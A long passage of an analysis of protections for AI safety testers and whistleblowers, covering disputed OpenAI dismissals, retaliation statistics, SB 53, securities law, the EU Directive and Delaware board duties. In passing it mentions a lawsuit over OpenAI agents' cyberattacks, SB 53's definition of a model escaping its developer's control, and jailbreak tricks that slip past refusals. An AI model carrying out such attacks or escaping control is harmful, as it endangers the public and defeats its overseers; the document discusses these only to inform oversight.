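Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the first news report by saying that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", Common Dreams reported. OpenAI hadn't named the employees at that point. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats sent Altman a letter asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep a pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The letter puts pressure on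 the company but doesn't establish what happened.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries by withholding details of other incidents. The lawsuit could make documents about the Hugging Face investigation public, and these might mention Korbak and Balesni. But a court could decide whether OpenAI tested its models recklessly without examining why it dismissed three staff.

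The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to limit what outside auditors could see. ITPro reported that OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the partnership continued. The limits on METR's new assessment partly confirm the fear about auditors' access, although OpenAI had argued over METR's access well before the dismissals.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

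OpenAI had been through a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a team that studied how to control very capable AI. He gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi introduced it as the story "at least according to Leopold".

Aschenbrenner says he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some directors, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. Months later it dismissed him for leaking. According to him, the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after checking it for sensitive material. He says this was normal practice at the time. When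 he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

He also says OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason he was fired instead of given another warning. If he remembers this correctly, it almost directly answers the question about the imaginary colleague, because someone who had shared the same document without writing to the board would have kept his job.

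An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work, including his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. But OpenAI's response about its security doesn't show why it dismissed him.

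In both cases, OpenAI objected to researchers sharing information with outside experts, and the researchers replied that they had removed anything sensitive and followed normal practice. Aschenbrenner and Balesni had also each taken a safety matter to a director. Aschenbrenner says he received a formal warning for contacting the board, but nobody has produced evidence that Balesni's conversation with a director counted against him. OpenAI also gave Aschenbrenner a much more specific reason, so outsiders can at least discuss whether his document was harmless.

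thezvi suspects that this experience influenced how OpenAI behaved in 2026, since explaining the earlier dismissal had made the company look worse. That would be an unfortunate lesson to draw, but it does mean that silence is weak evidence of guilt. A company with a good reason and a company with a bad one may both have decided that explanations only cause trouble.

Critics also point to a pattern. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". A series of disputed dismissals should make us somewhat more suspicious of the next one. But the public hears mainly about dismissals that somebody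 disputes, and in a company full of people who worry about AI, many of those who leave for ordinary reasons will also have criticised its safety work. To judge whether there is a pattern, we need to know how often OpenAI dismisses outspoken employees compared with similar colleagues who keep quiet.

### How often companies retaliate

Nobody has published a retaliation rate for AI testers, and the figures from other industries vary widely. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud and whose names were known, 82% said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

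The Ethics and Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, instead surveys ordinary employees. Among Americans who had reported misconduct at work, 22% said in 2013 that they had suffered retaliation. The figure was 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020.

These numbers do not measure the risk a tester takes by sending a report to Compliance. Dyck and colleagues looked at large frauds that became public, so their sample leaves out cases where a manager quietly fixed the problem after an employee's warning. They also couldn't include people who stayed anonymous, who would have been harder for a company to punish.

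Studying only the cases that become public can greatly overstate how often employees suffer retaliation. Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem, and their companies resolve 900 of the cases internally and retaliate against 5% of those employees. The other 100 employees go public, and 80% of them suffer retaliation. The overall rate is 12.5% (125 of 1,000 employees), but a researcher who studied only the public cases would find a rate of 80%.

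The surveys avoid this problem because they include people whose reports never made the news. But they rely on employees' own judgement of why something happened to them, and they count milder treatment, such as being ignored by a supervisor, along with dismissal. Reported retaliation by American employers also more than tripled in seven years, and actual retaliation is unlikely to have risen that much. Changes in the survey's method may explain some of the increase, and the pandemic made 2020 an unusual year at work.

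Other biases make the risk look smaller than it is. The employees with the most to fear may never report a concern, and so never be counted among those punished for reporting one. Some who do suffer retaliation sign settlements that prevent them from talking about it. And a survey of employees wouldn't include an outside red-teamer who stops being invited back.

Retaliation is common enough that a tester should plan for it. But even the most alarming of these figures is weak evidence that a particular company retaliated against a particular person, because employees guilty of misconduct can also claim retaliation. A tester needs the facts of her own case to judge whether it happened to her.

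### What a dismissal does to colleagues

A dismissal can silence other people even if the company had a good reason for it. Colleagues see three people who talked to outside safety groups lose their jobs on the same afternoon, and they have to decide what that means for them without seeing the investigators' file.

The earlier calculation about speaking up shows how large this effect could be. A tester facing a 20% risk of removal would speak up only if she valued changing the decision at more than twice her loss. If the dismissals convince her that the risk is 40%, she has to value it at more than four times her loss. This is true whatever the real reason for the dismissals, because she acts on what she believes.

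Unclear rules make this worse, because people also avoid harmless conduct that they think might be forbidden. If OpenAI had said that the three sent a description of Astra's design to an outsider, other researchers could avoid doing that and keep talking to METR about everything else. OpenAI said only that they mishandled sensitive information, so a cautious employee may decide not to talk to METR at all.

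Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The Hans India reported that Wang worried employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really happening. Such fear would be particularly damaging to the embedded assessments that began soon afterwards, because evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look.

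The evidence for this fear comes mainly from the three, who have an interest in showing that their dismissals did harm. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff from before and after October. Employees haven't all fallen silent. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic described them to Mills. But they spoke anonymously to a journalist, and some of them may still have been afraid to send a signed report to Compliance.

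OpenAI could reduce the fear without reopening the cases by publishing rules on what employees may discuss with evaluators, which channels they may use, and what happens to someone who breaks a rule by accident. Staff could then compare the next dismissal with the rules. An independent review would do more, provided the reviewer could tell staff whether the evidence supported the stated reason and whether OpenAI had treated employees who hadn't spoken up the same way. If OpenAI was right, a finding in its favor would help it, because its own denials haven't reassured staff.

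## Taking a concern outside the company: what the law protects

OpenAI's policy lets people take a concern to a government authority at any time without telling the company. But a policy is only a promise, and the law protects a tester only if she meets its conditions. These concern her status, what she warns about, whom she tells and what she had reason to believe. If she fails to meet one, the company may be free to remove her even if she was right about the danger.

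None of this is legal advice. The rules vary from place to place and change often, so a tester should show her contract to an employment lawyer before she contacts anyone outside the company.

### What makes a disclosure protected

American legislators wrote most whistleblower laws for employees because they were concerned about dismissal. An outside red-teamer has no job at the developer to lose, so the law may not protect her, even where it protects an employee who reruns her test.

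Whether the law protects someone who reports a concern depends on its subject, because these laws usually cover reports of illegal conduct. In 2022 Labenz feared that OpenAI's next model would be too powerful to control, but he would have struggled to name a law that OpenAI was breaking. Some laws also cover reports of dangers to the public, though usually only specific and substantial ones.

Most laws list the people a whistleblower may tell, typically a regulator, the police or a manager, and sometimes a legislator. Journalists are rarely on the list, so a tester could be protected when she writes to an attorney general but not when she sends the same letter to a newspaper.

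A tester can be protected even if her concern turns out to be wrong. The usual standard is a reasonable belief, meaning that someone with her knowledge could sensibly have drawn the same conclusion from the same facts. A record showing that a trick worked in 14 of 20 attempts would help to meet this standard, but a general sense that the company is reckless would not.

### California's SB 53

The most relevant American law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It covers frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million.

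SB 53's special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone whose job is to test whether models can help with biological weapons clearly qualifies, but a sales engineer who notices the same flaw does not. It is less clear whether the law covers a product engineer who occasionally reviews safety results.

The definition doesn't mention contractors. This was probably deliberate, because SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, expressly covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the most serious risks. A court can sometimes decide that someone a company calls a contractor is legally an employee, but a contractor can't be sure of this when deciding whether to speak.

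A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
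- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information that is already publicly available in much the same form. An employee reporting a chatbot's dangerous answer about pathogens should therefore explain what the answer adds to public information. Many other serious concerns also fall outside the definition. For example, a chatbot that encouraged hundreds of vulnerable people to harm themselves, one at a time, would probably not count, because any deaths would not arise from a single incident.

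An employee can also report that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. These forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This ground will often be easier to use, because an employee who knows that her company skipped a test its framework requires can report that without having to argue about how many people might die.

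California law protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though members of the public can report serious AI incidents to it. An employee would be safer writing to the Attorney General, who can pass the report on. The list doesn't name directors either. A director may count as someone with authority over the employee, but an employee can avoid that question by using the company's own channel.

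Large developers must give covered employees a way to report these matters anonymously. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for updating someone who raises a safety concern, so a covered employee who reports anonymously has a legal right to more than the policy promises. The quarterly briefing is much less useful before a launch, because officers and directors might not see a report for three months if it is sent the day after a briefing.

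An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected against retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore report it and be unprotected if the company works out who she is.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, applies even to employees who lack SB 53's special protection. It covers reports of lawbreaking, so it could protect the sales engineer for reporting a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Luskin (2025) criticized SB 53 in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but welcomed its secure channel and its requirement that companies tell employees about their rights.

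Since 2022, New York's general whistleblower law has protected individual independent contractors as well as employees. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Illinois's general law has covered reports of similar dangers since 2025, but it protects employees and not genuine contractors.

### Securities law and OpenAI's exit agreements

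Before SB 53, AI staff in the United States often had to rely on laws meant to protect investors. The most useful is Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which forbids anyone to stop a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. The ban covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to both private and listed companies, and the person reporting doesn't have to be an employee.

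A dangerous model isn't in itself a violation of securities law. A tester may have something to report to the SEC if the company tells investors that its safeguards work when it knows they don't, but probably not if the company tells investors nothing or admits the risk.

Protection against being fired is narrower still. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report fraud at listed companies, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that it also protects employees of those companies' contractors. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes how much the law's wording can matter. According to two senators who wrote the whistleblower provision, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries.

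OpenAI's exit agreements show how securities law can help AI staff. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned that could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

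Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents that bore Altman's signature and gave OpenAI similar powers over former employees' equity. The signature made his claim not to have known harder to accept, though it doesn't prove he had read the clauses. Within days of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the provisions and released them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

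The withdrawal left open whether the agreements had been legal. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to waive their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC is not publicly known to have penalised OpenAI over the agreements.

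Rule 21F-17 was well suited to this complaint, which was about silencing people, because the rule forbids silencing them regardless of what they wanted to say. It would have helped an employee much less if their only complaint was that OpenAI had tested a model too hastily.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, between Piper's reports and the news of the SEC complaint, thirteen current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, while Kokotajlo and the others gave their names. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, while governments don't yet regulate many of the risks that worried them.

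They asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested equity. They would give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff raise such concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

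The fourth principle drew the most serious objections. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that the field needed some protection for whistleblowers but thought the letter would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He warned that disclosing a leading company's secrets could be dangerous. He also thought product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected those staff to go public after losing an argument.

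The signatories had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. But an employee would often have to judge for herself whether that process was adequate or had failed. Achiam's objection is therefore strong against publishing details of a model, but much weaker against giving them privately to a regulator or an independent expert who can keep a secret.

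OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that rigorous debate was important. SB 53 has since required large developers to follow part of the second principle, but only for covered employees and catastrophic risks. The protections proposed in the letter covered only current and former employees, so contractors and outside red-teamers would have gained little from them.

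### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman in August 2024 asking about the exit agreements. In May 2025 he introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with five co-sponsors from both parties. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office said restrictive agreements at AI companies discouraged staff from going to the federal government, and announced that 22 groups had backed the bill.

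The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security lapse that might allow someone to steal advanced AI, a breach of federal law in developing or using AI, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. It would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act. It does not mention journalists.

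A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If it had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could ask for a jury trial in federal court. The remedies would include getting her job back, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, even one that sent disputes to private arbitration.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to remove the words about an appropriate response. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded badly, and that an employer could defend itself with any cosmetic response. Removing the words would clearly improve the bill. But the problem is a little smaller than they suggest, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that the conduct meets the definition, even if they are wrong.

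Gitau and colleagues also point out that people who work for outside evaluators are not employed by the developer whose model they test. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower. As drafted, it would probably stop an evaluator from dismissing an employee who reported a developer to Congress, but it wouldn't stop the developer from ending her access to the model. The researchers propose covering anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would protect evaluators' employees and many unpaid red-teamers.

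The bill is not law. The U.S. Senate sent it to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee in May 2025. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but the bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

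### The European Union

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects a company's employees as well as self-employed people, volunteers, trainees, and people who work for its contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment.

A person can report any organisation they deal with through work, so a tester employed by one company can report another whose model she tests. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it falls within the Directive's scope.

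The Directive covers breaches of certain EU laws, and since 2 August 2026 these have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the article that extends the Directive to the Act. The European Commission explained in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* that, before that date, a tester might have been protected if the conduct they reported also breached other rules, such as those on product safety or personal data.

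The Directive doesn't cover a danger that breaches no EU law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, so many safety concerns could also involve a breach. The Directive covers past breaches, breaches that are very likely to happen, and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. Under the last of these, a tester could report tests that a company had designed to make a model look safer than it was, even if the company had technically run every required test.

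The EU's Whistleblower Directive generally requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. Companies must open it to their workers and may also open it to contractors and volunteers. Anyone the Directive covers can go straight to a public authority instead. The Directive protects public disclosures only in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public.

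People can report concerns to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone "professionally connected" to a provider of such a model can use its online form. They can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Directive treats a report to an EU body the same way as a report to a national authority.

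The AI Office aims to tell whistleblowers what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. That is too slow for a release two weeks away, although the office could act before it replies. Protection also depends on the national laws that put the Directive into effect, and some member states may be late in adopting them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

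People outside Europe may be able to use the tool, since AIWI describes it as open to anyone who learned of a breach through their work. But using it doesn't necessarily give an American tester protection under European law. If a company in California dismissed her there, she would probably have to rely on American law.

### Who has to prove what

A company rarely admits that it removed someone for speaking up, so whether a claim succeeds may depend on who has to prove the motive.

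| Law | What the whistleblower has to show | What the company then has to show |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | That her report was probably a contributing factor in her removal | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have removed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | The same | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have removed her anyway |
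| EU Whistleblower Directive | That she made a protected report and suffered harm | That it had properly justified grounds for what it did |

Under SB 53, an employee has to show that her complaint contributed to her dismissal, but not that it was the main reason. The company then has to prove that it would have dismissed her even if she hadn't complained. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that it would have. The company would win on that point under the ordinary civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely than not. It would lose under SB 53, which requires clear and convincing evidence that the claim is highly probable.

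The Directive requires less proof from the whistleblower at the start. She doesn't have to show that the harm she suffered was connected to her report, because a court presumes that it was and the company has to rebut that presumption.

These rules matter most when the company holds the evidence. OpenAI has kept most of its reasons for the October dismissals private, which it can do in a press dispute. If one of the three had a valid claim under SB 53 and showed that speaking up had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to support its reasons with evidence that persuaded a court.

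Gitau and colleagues go further and propose that the law presume retaliation if an employer acts against a tester within 90 days of a report. The company could rebut the presumption, but it would need good records, particularly if the tester reports so often that any dismissal would fall within 90 days of a report.

SB 53 also lets an employee ask for a temporary court order while her case continues, and the court must consider whether the company's treatment of her would scare her colleagues out of speaking up. The order can't protect her from dismissal for unrelated misconduct. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her reasonable legal fees.

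### Four people with the same concern

Suppose a large developer in California is about to release a model that gives biologists expert help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The developer claims in its published safety report that a new filter has solved the problem. Four people know that nobody has tested the filter properly, and all four have warned the developer without getting an answer.

| Person | Protection today | Best outside recipient | What the developer might still do |
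|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee in California | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | California's Attorney General | Dismiss her and try to prove an independent reason |
| Agency contractor in California | Perhaps section 1102.5, mainly against the agency | A California authority | Ask the agency for someone else |
| Unpaid red-teamer in the United States | Very little against loss of access | A lawyer first, then an authority | Stop inviting her |
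| Evaluator's employee in the EU | The Whistleblower Directive | The AI Office or a national authority | End the evaluator's access and contest the claim from abroad |

In the United States, the employee has the strongest protection of the three. She can report both the danger and the misleading statement, so her protection doesn't depend entirely on whether a court agrees that more than 50 people were at risk. If she also sends her evidence to a newspaper, SB 53 won't protect that disclosure.

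The contractor may have done the same work, but the agency employs her. California's general law may stop the agency from dismissing her for reporting a breach, but the developer can still ask for a replacement. The federal bill wouldn't clearly fix this, because its protection also depends on who pays her. It would do more for a freelancer whom the developer pays directly.

The unpaid red-teamer is in the same position Labenz was in. She isn't an employee under SB 53, and a developer that pays her nothing doesn't seem to be her employer under the federal bill. A lawyer could argue that free access to a valuable model is compensation, but no court has considered this because the bill isn't law.

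She can still write to the Attorney General like anyone else, and her main worry may be a lawsuit for breaking her non-disclosure agreement. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects her from liability under trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. Her letter should therefore describe the misleading safety report as well as the danger. The act won't restore her access, and a company might still sue her for breach of contract.

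The evaluator's employee has the broadest protection on paper. She can report a developer she has never worked for if the facts suggest a breach of the AI Act. The Directive also protects her employer, so the developer shouldn't cancel the evaluator's contract to punish her. But enforcing this against a company in California could be slow and difficult. It is also less clear whether the AI Act would help if the developer planned to use the model only internally.

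### Would federal law override state protections?

Congress has been considering whether to replace state AI laws with a single national standard. A discussion draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, along with new protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, then split it into 11 bills.

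One of these is the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate the largest developers. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors' announcement, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes a national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, but doesn't mention whistleblowers.

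The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve laws that apply generally, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California's section 1102.5 applies to employers in every industry, so it would very probably survive.

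It is harder to tell whether SB 53's whistleblower rules fall within the three areas. The ban on retaliation looks like employment law and doesn't obviously belong to any of them. But a company might argue that the requirements for an anonymous channel and quarterly briefings are rules on reporting risks, and that Congress has overridden them. The sponsors could prevent this dispute by adding a sentence that preserves state protection for whistleblowers.

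SB 53 could also become weaker even if its ban on retaliation survived. A covered employee can now report that her company has broken California's transparency rules. If federal law displaced those rules, she might have no breach of state law to report and would have to prove a danger instead. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act could protect her in that case, because it covers breaches of federal law, but Congress would have to pass it too.

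Trahan has since become more supportive of state laws, calling in a 19 November summary for a federal minimum that would leave more protective ones in place. SB 53's stronger rules should survive under that approach, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective when a federal rule covers more people and a state rule offers better remedies.

President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override some of them. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to erase state laws. Neither measure repeals SB 53, so its protections remain in force unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

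Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a debate between Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, an industry representative and Butler. Fiefia plans to reintroduce a state bill that would protect employees who disclose problems at AI companies. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes a broad federal override of state law less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that contractors and outside testers will get the federal protection they now lack.

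## What a board must do to hear from its testers

Testers rarely need a whistleblower law if the company's directors have already heard their concerns. Before November 2023, OpenAI's directors may have heard little beyond what management chose to tell them. Helen Toner, who joined the board in 2021, said in a May 2024 interview that Sam Altman had withheld information from the directors for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied to them. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her saying that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter.

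Toner also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors couldn't know how well those processes worked. This matters more to testers than the story about Twitter. Hagey's *The Optimist* gives an example. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the company's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

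Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, rejected Toner's account in The Economist. They wrote that the law firm WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people, including Toner, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security. They also wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming, and that ChatGPT began as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

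The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner says the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, and WilmerHale also blamed a breakdown in trust. The model's age may explain why management didn't consider ChatGPT a matter for the board. But neither the new directors' article nor OpenAI's published summary of the review settles what Altman had told the old board about safety processes.

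Whether or not Altman was honest, the directors relied on him for facts that others at the company also knew. When Toner asked to see the approvals, she got a different answer from the one he had given.

### What Delaware law expects

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as the company's state of incorporation, and OpenAI's main operating company is also a Delaware corporation. Delaware law therefore governs the duties their directors owe the company. Since the Caremark decision of 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the business. Directors can breach this duty by never setting up a system to inform themselves about a central risk, or by knowingly ignoring the warnings such a system produces. A shareholder who sues has to show bad faith, so a board that made an honest but poor attempt usually wins.

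In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming reports about contamination in the years before the deaths. The directors heard favourable news about food safety, but the board's minutes gave no sign that they ever heard about these reports.

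The directors answered that Blue Bell followed the regulations, had safety manuals and underwent inspections. The court let the claim go ahead, replying that the company's managers did these things and the case was about what the board had done to keep itself informed. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

Two years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors heard about it only when management chose to raise it. Boeing's internal process for reviewing safety problems had no link to the board. The court also allowed a claim that the directors had ignored a warning by treating the first crash as a public relations problem and accepting management's assurances that the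 plane was safe. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

Neither case went to trial, and at this early stage a court assumes the shareholders' allegations are true. But in both, omissions from the minutes hurt the board's case. An AI developer's directors would be in a similar position if they had never discussed safety test results and the testers had no way to reach them.

But the duty may not cover every danger that worries a tester. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. Shareholders alleged that the full board hadn't discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack. The judge found the oversight poor but not in bad faith, and noted that the directors hadn't allowed the company to break the law. SB 53 requires large developers to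 follow their published safety frameworks, so a board that ignored reports of skipped tests would have a weaker defense than one that misjudged a danger no law covers.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that corporate officers must report serious warning signs in their own area to their superiors or the board. A safety executive who withheld a tester's objection could be at fault even if the directors weren't, although a shareholder would again have to prove bad faith.

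This is a low standard. A committee that meets four times a year and reads management's summary would probably satisfy a Delaware court, even if it never heard from a tester. Directors who want to hear from testers have to arrange it themselves.

### Getting closer to the testers

The committee can start by meeting testers without executives in the room. A red-teamer who thinks the launch date has influenced a risk rating would find it hard to say so in front of the executive who set the date. The New York Stock Exchange already requires the audit committees of its listed companies to meet internal and outside auditors separately from management.

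Directors may act on a tester's concern after hearing only one side. The tester may not know about a safeguard that another team has built, and a chief executive who finds the board acting on private complaints may stop trusting the directors. The committee should therefore put the tester's claim to management before deciding anything, and leave out the tester's name where it can.

The meeting will achieve little if the safety team sends three testers it likes. The committee can instead pick from a list of everyone who tested the model, including contractors, and hold a meeting before every major release, so that an invitation doesn't mark anyone as a troublemaker.

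Most testers will never meet a director, so the committee also needs their objections in writing, and one page for each is enough. Management can attach its reply, but it shouldn't edit the original. Blue Bell's directors had received the good news about food safety without the bad, and a summary written by the people responsible for a launch can easily leave out the bad news too.

Lawyers may dislike giving the board testers' written objections, because Delaware shareholders can demand to see board minutes and papers, and a warning that the board overlooked would be useful evidence against it. Testers might also write more cautiously if they expected to be quoted in court. But the Blue Bell and Boeing directors got into trouble partly because their records contained so little about safety. A board that reads an objection, asks for a response and records its reasons is much better placed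 than one that can show only that it never heard the objection.

Directors should also use the model themselves. The director who met Labenz in 2022 had only seen a demonstration of GPT-4. An afternoon using it would have given her some idea of how capable it was and helped her notice if management's description seemed wrong.

A director who casually tries the model herself can be falsely reassured. If she asks for help with a speech, she will probably get a good answer, even from a model that would also help someone make a weapon. If she tries a known trick for getting past the model's refusals, and it works one time in ten, she may still see only refusals. She will learn more by sitting with a tester who runs the prompts that caused the concern, and then reading the full results rather than relying on the few she saw.

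#### Independent advisers

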